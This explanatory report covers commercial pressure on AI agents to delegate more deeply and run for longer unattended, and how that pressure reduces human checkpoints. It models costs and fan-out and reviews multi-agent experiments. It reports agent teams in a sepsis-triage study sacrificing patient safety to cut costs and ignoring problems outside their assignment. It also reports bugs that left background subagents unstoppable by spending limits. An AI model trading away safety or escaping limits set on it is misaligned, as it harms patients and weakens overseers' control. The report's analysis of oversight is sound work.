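# Commercial pressures toward deeper and more autonomous delegation by AI agents

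## What does deeper and more autonomous delegation mean?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take actions in a loop until it finishes its task, stops, or someone stops it. The clearest examples are in software, where Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read a company's code, change it and test the result. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made it easier for agents to start other agents, work with nobody watching, and proceed without a person's approval. They earn money when agents do more work, and their customers hope to save money on labour, so the change has commercial as well as technical causes.

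*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a sequence of decisions that allocates a task and also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability for it. Delegation in this sense involves more than dividing up a task, and the paper largely leaves aside the trivial case of a program calling a subroutine. Someone who asks an agent to repair a payroll system also hands over some of the authority to decide how. The agent can pass that authority on to other agents, or use it for a long time before anyone checks what it has done.

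### Subagents, context windows and checkpoints

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. The lead agent splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results, and it is usually the only agent the person deals with. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as an isolated copy of the model that has its own context window and returns only its result. The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once. Its size is measured in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and usage is usually priced by the token. Anthropic's (2026) Claude Code changelog lists Claude Fable 5.2 with a window of one million tokens and prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

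Even a window of that size fills up. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a session can become less reliable as search results, test logs and error messages pile up around the original request. A subagent can read the logs in its own window and send back a paragraph, but information is lost because the task and the findings are both rewritten as they pass between models. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a subagent in Claude Code normally starts without the conversation so far. It works from a task message written by the model above it, usually along with the project's standing instructions, and that model then reads only the subagent's final report.

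A human checkpoint is a point at which work waits for a person to approve, correct or reject it. The smallest kind is the permission prompt, which comes before a single action such as running a command. A much larger one is the pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before it becomes part of the project. Refusing a permission prompt prevents the action, while refusing a pull request keeps bad code out of the product but doesn't undo what the agent did along the way, such as emailing a customer.

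### Four dimensions of delegation

Talk of "more autonomous" agents tends to run together four quantities that can move separately:

- Delegation depth is the number of layers of agents between the person's request and the agent that acts. A single agent working directly for a person has a depth of zero.
- Concurrency is the number of agents working for one person at the same time.
- The length of an unattended run is the time during which no person approves, answers or watches.
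- The number of human checkpoints is how often the work has to wait for someone. Autonomy grows as this number falls.

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an agent to update a company's billing software for a new sales tax. The agent works for an hour, waits while the developer approves a change to the customer database, works for another hour and opens a pull request. The following variations change one detail at a time.

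Only the depth increases if the agent hands the job to a subagent, which hands it to a subagent of its own, while each waits for the one below. Willison, a software developer who writes about coding agents, describes the simplest subagent this way, with the parent pausing while it runs. Only the concurrency increases if the developer personally starts five agents at once, for invoices, refunds, credit notes, reports and reminder emails, and they share one database change and one pull request. Only the unattended run gets longer if the tax has different rules in forty regions, so that a single agent needs eight hours before each of the same two stops. The only change is a missing checkpoint if the developer happens to be watching the screen when the agent changes the database without waiting.

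| Version of the billing job | Depth | Agents at once | Longest unattended run | Human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 1 hour | 2 |
| Chain of subagents | 2 | 1 | 1 hour | 2 |
| Five agents side by side | 0 | 5 | 1 hour | 2 |
| Forty sets of tax rules | 0 | 1 | 8 hours | 2 |
| No wait before the database change | 0 | 1 | 1 hour | 1 |

The last row depends on the difference between watching and approving. Work stops at a checkpoint until someone approves it, while a person who is only watching has to notice a problem and react in time. If the developer had been at lunch, removing the approval would also have merged two one-hour runs into one two-hour run, which is the more usual outcome.

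OpenAI's Codex also separates these dimensions, with one setting for the number of agents open at once, another for how deeply they may nest, and a third for how long a job may run. Real cases combine the dimensions differently. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. The run was long and highly concurrent, but its prescribed hierarchy was shallow, with one lead and 999 helpers. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes nearly the reverse. A small computer in the developer's own setup starts Claude Code five times a day to work unattended on eight software projects, and every run ends in pull requests that Holloran reviews and merges by hand.

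Depth and concurrency can also compound each other. If every agent may keep *b* subagents active, and the tree may reach *d* levels below the lead, the tree can hold 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* agents. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* contains a sample configuration with five children per agent and two levels, which allows 31 agents. At OpenClaw's default depth of five, five children per agent would allow 3,906 agents, but a separate limit on total concurrency prevents this.

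That growth explains some of what happened to Claude Code in the summer of 2026. In June Anthropic (2026) let subagents start their own subagents, and capped the chain at five levels to prevent runaway trees. *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026), written for a company that resells Anthropic's products, reports that the July 21 release turned nesting off by default and limited simultaneous subagents to 20. Users can change both limits. Between those releases, Anthropic also made subagents run in the background by default, though their permission prompts still appear in the user's main session. Delegation has therefore not deepened steadily, since the product's default depth rose and fell within about six weeks, even as more of its work moved out of view. In October the company published *Building agents* (Anthropic, 2026), a guide to when developers should use fewer subagents.

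When a company removes a checkpoint, people have one fewer chance to stop or redirect the work. Adding agents also increases the number that people would have to stop.

Software bugs can prevent people from stopping an agent. Ishikawa lists two examples among the faults fixed in the July release: a spending limit that did not halt subagents already running in the background, and background command sessions that could become impossible to stop on a heavily loaded machine. Deeper delegation can also let errors through unnoticed. In a chain from agent A to B to C, a small misreading of the request can pass through every link because no agent receives an instruction that looks clearly wrong. Tomašev and colleagues describe this with a term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", which means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They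 want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it, which would put a checkpoint back into the chain.

### The main product forms of late 2026

The oldest of the current forms is the interactive session, in which a person types a request into a terminal, editor or chat window, watches the steps appear and answers permission prompts. Vendors have been reducing the number of prompts even here, for example with modes that replace them with automated safety checks. A setting that Anthropic added to Claude Code on November 6 instead refuses any action that would have needed a prompt, and the agent carries on without it. This removes the wait for approval without giving the agent more authority.

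A background task in the cloud runs on a vendor's servers, so it continues after the user closes their laptop. The user comes back later to a result or a pull request. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) covers a public beta of June 9 in which Anthropic added scheduling to its hosted agent service, so runs can begin without a person starting them. To support long runs, the service stores the session record outside the model's context window, where the agent can look up earlier events that no longer fit. An agent that holds passwords for ten unattended hours can do more damage than one that holds them for a minute under supervision. A summary of a conference talk on the service (AI Engineer, 2026) gives this as a reason to store credentials apart from the place where the agent's code runs.

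When a team has a lead agent, the person briefs that agent and it organises the rest. Willison (2026) observed in March that coding agents widely supported subagents, and the teams have grown since. In May Anthropic (2026) introduced workflows in which Claude writes a script that directs dozens to hundreds of subagents. Agents have also begun to decide when to delegate. At OpenAI's Ultra setting, ChatGPT can hand suitable work to subagents without being asked, whereas at lower settings users have to ask for parallel work. The hierarchy has a practical basis. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as lasting peers with no one clearly in charge.

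An always-on agent acts without a fresh request. The name describes the user's impression, since the agent spends most of its time inactive. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developers' guide from November, sets out the cycle behind it:

1. An event reaches an inbox. It may be a message from another program, a scheduled task or the end of a background job. A small piece of software writes the event to a durable list, usually a database table.
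2. A separate program, the worker, takes the event from the list and wakes the agent. If the event sources called the agent directly, two simultaneous events could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event altogether. The inbox also records the status of each event and filters out duplicates.
3. The agent runs. It opens a session, which is the transcript of its messages and tool calls, and works in the same loop as any other agent until it has dealt with the event.
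4. The agent saves what happened to a store that outlasts the session, and the next run can draw on it.
5. The agent goes back to sleep and uses no tokens until another event arrives.

Besides the inbox, the design needs timers, a memory, permissions and an outbox that delivers results to the user. In the billing case, a failed payment at three in the morning could start the agent, which would trace the failure to the new tax code, open a pull request with a correction and stop. Nobody would have asked for that correction, and the developer's only request may be a standing instruction several months old. This makes the length of an unattended run harder to state, because each run may last four minutes while the agent goes weeks without human attention.

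Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes much the same sleep-and-wake arrangement, in which saved data survives the pauses but working memory does not. Agent Sandbox's *Agents in Sandbox* instead shows OpenClaw running as a continuous service in a container that stays up indefinitely. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* distinguishes a process that runs for hours or days on one job from an agent whose identity and memory outlive any single job, and adds that real products blur this distinction.

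Anthropic attributes the recent return of always-on agents to better judgment in its models and to falling costs. It reports that Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, compared with a 40% drop on typical work. Anthropic sells both models, and the benchmark figure excludes what customers spend on checking the work.

### Whose interests differ

Model companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell tokens or subscriptions that include them. Subagents use more tokens than a single agent on a comparable job, as OpenAI tells its users, because each one calls the model and its tools separately. Other firms build products on these models. Asana, a work-management software company, runs agents on Claude as "teammates" with limited roles and a shared memory, as its chief product officer explains in Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026). Such a firm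 buys from the model company and sells to its own customers, so it gains from agents that do more but answers to those customers when the agents fail.

A firm that buys AI agents wants finished work for less money, and it bears much of the loss when the work is wrong. Its interests can differ from those of the employee who supervises the agents. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), which draws on the company's own staff, treats human attention as the scarce resource. Some teams there cap the amount of work agents do in a day, so that the review queue stays manageable and people keep their skills. Staff first review everything by hand, then give an agent more freedom, one type of task at a time, after repeated successes. This procedure is sensible, but Anthropic has a strong reason to study its own product. At another firm, a manager may already be counting on the hours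 saved, which could leave the supervising employee less time for review.

Economists know part of this as the principal–agent problem, in which whoever does a job may have different aims from whoever ordered it and may withhold information. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, but it fits the companies in the chain at least as well, since the vendor who recommends more agents also bills for them. People outside the chain have the least influence. A customer whose invoice shows the wrong tax, for example, had no say in the choice of agent or the number of checkpoints its work went through.

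## When do many parallel agents save time or money?

Extra agents save time only on the part of a job that several agents can do at once. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If one agent needs a time *T*, and a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, then *n* agents need

*T*(*n*) = *T* × [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*]

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes and 80% of the work can be split evenly among agents. The other 20 minutes go to steps that have to happen in order, such as planning the work and combining the results. Ten agents would cut the 80 minutes to 8 and finish the job in 28. A hundred agents would finish in 20.8 minutes, and no number of agents could finish in under 20.

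This leaves out the cost of working together. The lead agent has to write a brief for each subagent and read its report, and some subagents have to wait for files that others are changing. If all of this adds one minute per agent, the picture changes:

| Agents | Minutes under Amdahl's law | Minutes with coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 36 | 41 |
| 10 | 28 | 38 |
| 20 | 24 | 44 |
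| 80 | 21 | 101 |

The fastest team now has nine agents, and eighty agents take longer than one. If each agent adds *c* minutes of coordination, the best team size is roughly the square root of 80/*c*, so halving the coordination time makes it worth adding only about 40% more agents. The lead also has to wait for its slowest subagent. If nine of the ten finish their share in 8 minutes and the last takes 16, the 28-minute job takes 36 minutes, even if coordination takes no time.

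In practice, coordination time may grow faster than one minute per agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, counted the turns that agents took, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. A team of *n* agents took about 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724 turns in total, so doubling the team roughly tripled the turns. Extended to ten agents, the formula gives 157 turns, compared with 7.2 for an agent working alone. That is nearly 16 turns each, so the team would finish after the single agent even if all ten worked at once. However, the tasks were very short, and the formula was fitted to small teams. In a job of several thousand turns, the same amount of discussion could be a much smaller share of the work.

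### Why the token bill can rise as the wait falls

Agents use many tokens mainly because they keep rereading. Before each action, the model reads the whole session so far, and the result of that action is added to the text it reads next. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, with four attempts at each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-turn chat about code. Vendors charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, but this discounted rereading was still the largest part of the cost at every stage of the work for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the researchers examined most closely.

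Rereading means that splitting a job can make it either cheaper or more expensive. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the session. An agent that works for 100 steps reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 100,000, which comes to about 5 million. In Bai and colleagues' data, setting up and exploring the code took about 40% of the steps. So let 40 of the 100 steps be exploration, and let ten agents share the other 60. They could do this in two ways:

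- Every agent explores the code for itself and then does its share. Each works for 46 steps, and together they read about 10.8 million tokens, twice as many as the single agent.
- The lead explores alone and hands each of ten subagents a brief of 5,000 tokens, and each subagent then works for 6 steps. Together with the lead they read about 1.3 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the single agent's total.

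In both versions the user waits for 46 steps instead of 100, but one bill is eight times the other. The example ignores the discount on rereading and the higher price of output. Parallel agents can therefore save both time and money when a short brief is enough for each agent, but if each one has to understand the whole project first, the user pays for that work ten times.

Spending more doesn't reliably improve the result either. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four attempts at each problem by cost, accuracy rose a little between the cheapest and the second cheapest, then levelled off. The most expensive attempt cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and 30 times as much in extreme cases. In the expensive attempts, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Agents also tended to use more tokens on problems that every model failed than on those that every model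 solved, probably because they have no good way of telling when to give up.

This makes the bill hard to forecast. When the researchers asked the models to estimate their own token use in advance, the estimates were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, calls this unpredictability the fundamental obstacle to charging for agents by result (Smith, 2026, *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*). Someone who starts ten agents pays for ten runs of uncertain cost, and has to set a spending limit beforehand to be sure of the total.

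### From five subagents to a thousand agents

The best-known early argument for teams of agents came from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025. A lead agent planned how to answer a question and started three to five subagents, which searched the web at the same time. Willison (2025), previously sceptical of such systems, quotes the main result that Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. For example, the team could find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent failed after a slow series of searches. Parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

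The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic's single agents typically used about 4 times as many as a chat and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained about 80% of the variance in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore have come from the larger token budget, and a single agent with four times the tokens would have been a fairer comparison. Switching to a newer model also improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. One reason for using a team, the limit on how much a model can take in at once, has since weakened, because those models could take in 200,000 tokens, a fifth of what Claude Fable 5.2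 can.

By 2026 the teams were much larger. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem on September 4. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* dates the work to August 7 to 17. Over those 11 days, dozens of agents directed by one researcher wrote 13 million lines, using about 6 billion output tokens. Martin reports that the 1,000 agents in the November experiment took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens, and wrote a proof a seventh as long.

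That is nine times as fast for a third of the output, but the teams differed in more than size. The second team ran on a newer model and started with 60 statements to prove, a one-line description of each, the definitions they used, a one-sentence sketch of the classical approach, and 47 lemmas (smaller theorems) that the first project had already proved. However, it had no researcher steering it and didn't have Prove2Me, the specialised platform that had kept the first team organised. Anthropic calls this a toy experiment. Without a run by ten or a hundred agents using the same model and materials, the figures can't show how much the extra agents contributed.

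The token comparison also covers only what the agents wrote. At Fable 5.2's list price, 2 billion output tokens would cost about $80,000, but a thousand agents with separate context windows must also read a great deal, and reading made up most of the cost in Bai and colleagues' study. The comparison leaves out the computers the agents use, too. When Anthropic ran about 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. It instead gave each of the 1,000 agents its own small virtual machine and set up a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes.

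The proof was unusually suitable for a large team because agents could work on many statements separately, and the proof language Lean checked each piece, which kept wrong proofs out of the shared result. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run, has a similar advantage because it can be tested on plenty of existing code. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini of Anthropic, is one of the few reports to give a total cost in dollars. Sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, for $20,000 in model costs, and it could build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The report does not include a single-agent run for comparison.

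### Looking for flaws in parallel

Searching software for security flaws is also easy to divide among agents, since there are many places to look. In August 2026 Anthropic compared two ways of doing this in parallel. In the simpler one, each agent searched an assigned section of code and had no contact with the others. In the second, 45 agents received the same prompt and the same 15 open-source projects. They could talk on a forum, choose where to look and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were new and real.

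With Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw. The coordinated group found 266 using 27 million, or about 100,000 per flaw. However, Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, and roughly half of the group's flaws lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group's threefold advantage therefore seems to come largely from its freedom to search in easier places, which Anthropic could also have given to the independent agents.

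The group did do some things that isolated agents could not. Its members built tools, began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and kept finding new flaws at a steady rate throughout the run. Only 12 flaws turned up under both methods, so a company that wants to find as many as possible has a reason to use both. The choice of model mattered at least as much as how the agents were organised, since a coordinated group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

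The experiment compares agents that talk to each other with agents that don't, on a task where one agent's failure to spot a bug doesn't harm the others' work. Both methods used several agents, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of working in parallel.

### When the parts depend on one another

Anthropic then tried a task without that convenience, asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours with a shared code repository and a forum. All the games were bad. They ran at speeds that didn't suit human players, and their interfaces made little sense. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests into the common version, and the share fell steeply for the older models. Eighty agents running on Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests and closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them.

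Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only those on Sonnet 5 both shared code and merged most of it, so newer models may reduce this problem. Assigning the agents roles, or putting one in charge as chief executive, made little difference. Identical agents also explore poorly because they tend to have the same idea. In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents created a code branch with the same name.

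Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a similar disappointment at Cursor, which sells a coding tool. A long-running swarm built a web browser from scratch. This showed that the idea worked, but the browser was far from polished. Cursor has since redesigned its swarm.

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest test of which tasks split well among agents. They compared one agent with four kinds of team across six benchmarks and 260 configurations, giving each team the same total budget as the single agent. The table shows team results as percentage changes from the single agent's success rate.

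| Type of task | One agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks did not divide naturally in this way. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, though only the crafting needed doing.

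Averaged across all of Kim and colleagues' tests, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent. This is compatible with the 90.2% gain in Anthropic's research system, because Anthropic let its team use more tokens, while Kim and colleagues held the token budget fixed. A team is often a way to use more tokens on a problem at once, and when it can't use more, its advantage depends on how well the problem divides. Teams with a lead agent achieved about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as agents working alone.

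Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Coordination plausibly helps less when a single agent leaves fewer failures to fix, and the rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in a later check. But the statistical term behind it was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for all their results coming from just six benchmarks. The web and command-line rows also show that a low single-agent score is not enough to make a team worthwhile. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and two of the benchmarks used only 20 problems each, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

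Dividing a task also divides the information needed to do it. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups on other models. A subagent may likewise find the decisive detail but leave it out of its report because it doesn't know what the others have found.

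This helps to explain why Anthropic, in its October guide, advises many business customers to merge their subagents back into one main loop. Its staff had seen companies build a router to classify each request, a planner to break it up, and a specialist subagent for every team or type of problem. The resulting systems resembled the companies' organisation charts. In several comparisons, a single agent that loaded instructions and tools as needed often did better work than such a system, frequently at lower cost and with less delay. One company with a dozen specialists behind its customer-facing agent had trouble keeping a consistent tone, and the extra steps slowed the replies.

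Much of that structure adds layers of delegation without letting more work run in parallel. A request that passes through a router and a planner before it reaches a specialist has to wait for three models in turn. Anthropic still recommends subagents when a full context window measurably harms a single agent's work, when several tasks can run at once and their contexts aren't needed afterwards, and when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. This advice costs Anthropic some token sales in the short run, which makes it more credible than a vendor's advice to use more agents, although Anthropic also benefits if its customers' products work well.

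### Hidden costs of teams

A team of agents can finish sooner and at lower cost than a single agent but do worse work, which measuring only time and cost would miss. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. The paper compared programs built by one agent with those built by a manager and eight coders on the same model.

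The teams gave up more safety to save money. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. Because each coder wrote only one module, agents were less likely to test how the finished program treated patients. Those who noticed a problem often left it alone because it lay outside their assignment. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and having the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. Both are simple, but a customer has to know to ask for them. All the models came from Anthropic, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task.

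Parallel agents can also do worse than a single agent when they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated researchers who each had an agent, with all the agents sharing one overnight computing budget that was too small for everyone's jobs. Even when they could send messages, agents running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for one agent acting for everyone. Many agents did nothing, and with Sonnet 5 the share that acted at all fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

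These agents had separate users, so the result doesn't apply directly to a lead agent and its subagents. The setup is closer to an office where every developer runs a few agents on the same codebase. In a test of that kind, agents had to get fixes merged before a software release. Groups running Opus 5 achieved 81% of the best plan's value, compared with 92% for a single coordinator. The groups reached 97% when they had the release manager's order of priorities and a lead who dropped the least important item at the start. Agents from different users can evidently work together well, but someone has to set the priorities first.

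### What cheaper models change

The useful price for a customer is the cost per solved task, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. An agent that charges $2 an attempt and succeeds half the time costs $4 per solved task, more than the $3.33 for an agent that charges $3 and succeeds 90% of the time. By this measure, given the savings Anthropic reports for Opus 5.5, a task that cost $100 on Opus 5 would cost $22 on the long coding benchmark and $60 in typical work.

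Suppose a team still uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, as in Anthropic's 2025 figures, and succeeds equally often. A team on Opus 5.5 would then cost about $83 for the long task and $225 for typical work. The price cut makes teams more affordable for long tasks, since $83 is less than one Opus 5 agent used to cost. But a single Opus 5.5 agent would do the long task for $22, so a customer still needs a reason to want a team's extra speed or quality.

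The value of speed depends on what people do while the agents work. Suppose one agent does the 100-minute job from the earlier example for $5, and ten agents do it in 38 minutes for about $19. The extra $14 buys the result about an hour sooner. That is a bargain if a developer would otherwise sit waiting. If the developer runs the job in the background and works on something else, the hour may be worth almost nothing, unless a customer or another part of the project is waiting for the result. Vendors promote parallel agents and unattended runs together, but for many jobs, being able to leave the run unattended removes much of the reason to pay for parallel agents. The extra agents also don't reduce the time a person needs to check the result.

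### Which tasks reward many agents

Many agents are most useful when a task consists of many separate pieces that each need only a short explanation and can be checked easily and reliably. Computer-checked proofs meet all of these conditions. Broad research and the search for security flaws meet most of them, although their findings are harder to confirm than a proof. Financial analysis can also benefit when several independent sources bear on the same question. In these cases, a team is worth its extra tokens if the result is valuable and needed soon, or if the material would not fit in a single agent's context window.

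One agent is usually the better choice when each step depends on the last, as in the Minecraft tasks, or when it already succeeds often enough. It is also usually better for work that needs a consistent voice or design, such as a conversation with a customer or a computer game. Ordinary software work falls between the tasks that suit one agent and those that suit many. Kim and colleagues found that teams did slightly worse than single agents on isolated repairs, while Carlini's agents built a working compiler. A developer can sensibly assign ten unrelated bugs to ten agents, but if all ten worked on the same bug, they would mostly read the same code.

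## Why does human review become the costly step?

Ten agents that fix ten unrelated bugs produce ten pull requests, and someone has to review each one. Suppose an agent completes a task for $10, and a reviewer who costs the firm $60 an hour spends 20 minutes checking it. The check costs $20, two thirds of the total. If the agent's price then falls by 78%, as Anthropic reported for long coding tasks on Opus 5.5, the check makes up 90% of the new total. Further price cuts save the firm very little, so larger savings have to come from spending less on checking. Review can also cause most of the delay, since work that an agent finishes in five minutes rather than an hour may still wait until the next morning for a reviewer.

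### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers studied this problem long before AI agents could write code. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, express it roughly as

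agents per person ≈ *NT*/*IT* + 1

*NT*, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *IT*, the interaction time, is how long a person needs to get it working well again. For an AI agent, *IT* is roughly the time a person takes to check its work. The ratio *NT*/*IT* is the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first works alone, and the added 1 is the first robot itself.

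If each check takes one minute, a person's fan-out is 5 with agents that can work alone for four minutes and 61 with agents that can work alone for an hour. The person is equally busy in both cases, making 480 checks in an eight-hour day, but in the second case each check covers an hour of an agent's work instead of four minutes.

The fan-out rises from 5 to 61 only if the check still takes one minute, and an hour of work usually leaves more to read. If the check grows to 10 minutes, the fan-out is only 7. If it grows in proportion to the work, to 15 minutes, the fan-out stays at 5. Longer runs therefore let one person supervise many more agents only if that person examines a smaller share of the work or has better tools for examining it.

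The result also depends on the performance standard. Crandall and colleagues point out that a higher one shortens neglect time, so a firm can raise its number of agents per person by tolerating worse work. Greater autonomy can also leave the user with less free time. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that reasons independently for long periods but whose instructions would take very long to write because they must be in formal logic. Time spent briefing an AI agent likewise counts toward *IT*.

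Even then, the formula gives an upper limit for identical robots that don't depend on one another. People lose time switching between robots and recalling what each one was doing. If switching adds a minute to every one-minute check, the limit of 61 falls to 31. Mixed groups are harder still, because each robot has to be able to wait while the person deals with all the others. One robot that needs attention after four minutes would limit the group to five, unless the person visited it more often than the rest. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that it reports is more accurate than those based on neglect time.

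Most people are far below these limits. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, found that just over 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. By the formula, running three agents requires each to work alone for only twice as long as a check takes.

### When does a checkpoint pay for itself?

A firm can also save review time by checking less often. Suppose a task has ten steps, each costing $1 to run, and a check costs $5, or five minutes of the reviewer's time. Each step succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others. The firm could organise the work in two ways:

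- It checks every step and repeats any that failed. A step needs 1/*q* attempts on average, so the task costs 10 × ($1 + $5)/*q*.
- It checks once at the end and repeats the whole task if anything failed. All ten steps succeed with probability *q*^10, so the task costs ($10 + $5)/*q*^10.

This assumes that checks are perfect, that the agent runs all ten steps in every attempt even if an early one fails, and that the final check costs no more than checking a single step.

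If each step is 80% reliable, checking every step costs $75 and checking only once costs about $140. At 98% reliability, the costs fall to about $61 and $18. The two methods cost the same when the reliability of each step, *q*, is about 86% (*q*^9 = 1/4). If the firm keeps all its checks, better agents save it only $14, because most of the money goes to the reviewer. To reduce the cost to about $18, the firm has to remove checkpoints and check only once.

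It needn't remove them all at once. The table adds two intermediate schedules, in which the agent repeats only the steps since the last successful check.

| Reliability per step | Check every step | Every 2 steps | Every 5 steps | Once at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $75 | $55 | $61 | $140 |
| 90% | $67 | $43 | $34 | $43 |
| 98% | $61 | $36 | $22 | $18 |

The cheapest schedule has five checks when the agent is 80% reliable, two at 90% and one at 98%. A lower agent price also favors fewer checks, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. If each step costs 10 cents instead of $1, the reliability above which checking once is cheaper than checking every step drops from 86% to 79%. At 98% reliability, that price cut makes the task 60% cheaper with one check but only 15% cheaper with every step checked.

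So far, the only harm from a mistake has been the time and money needed to redo the work. Now suppose that every bad action does harm worth *H* unless a check stops it. At 98% reliability, an agent with one check at the end takes an average of 0.245 bad actions before it completes the task (ten steps, a 2% failure rate and 1.22 attempts). Dropping the other checks saves about $43, so checking every step becomes worthwhile again once *H* passes about $175. That is less than three hours of the reviewer's time, and sorting out a batch of wrong refunds could easily take that long.

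Adding a check halfway catches failed work earlier, but it only reduces the average number of bad actions from 0.245 to 0.221, because most of them have already happened by then. The position of the check matters more. If only the fifth step could do harm, perhaps because it sends emails to customers, the firm could check that step before it took effect and check again at the end. This would prevent all the harm for $22, compared with $61 for checking everything. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, than on drafts.

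Real reviewers miss some bad actions, so their checks are worth less than in this example.

### Why chains of AI steps grow

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar calculation into a general model of how firms divide work between people and AI. In the model, a "chain" is a run of consecutive steps that AI carries out, with a human checking only the last one. The expected human time for a chain is the time needed to request and check the last step, divided by the probability that every step succeeds. This has the same form as the cost of checking once in the ten-step example, except that it counts only human time.

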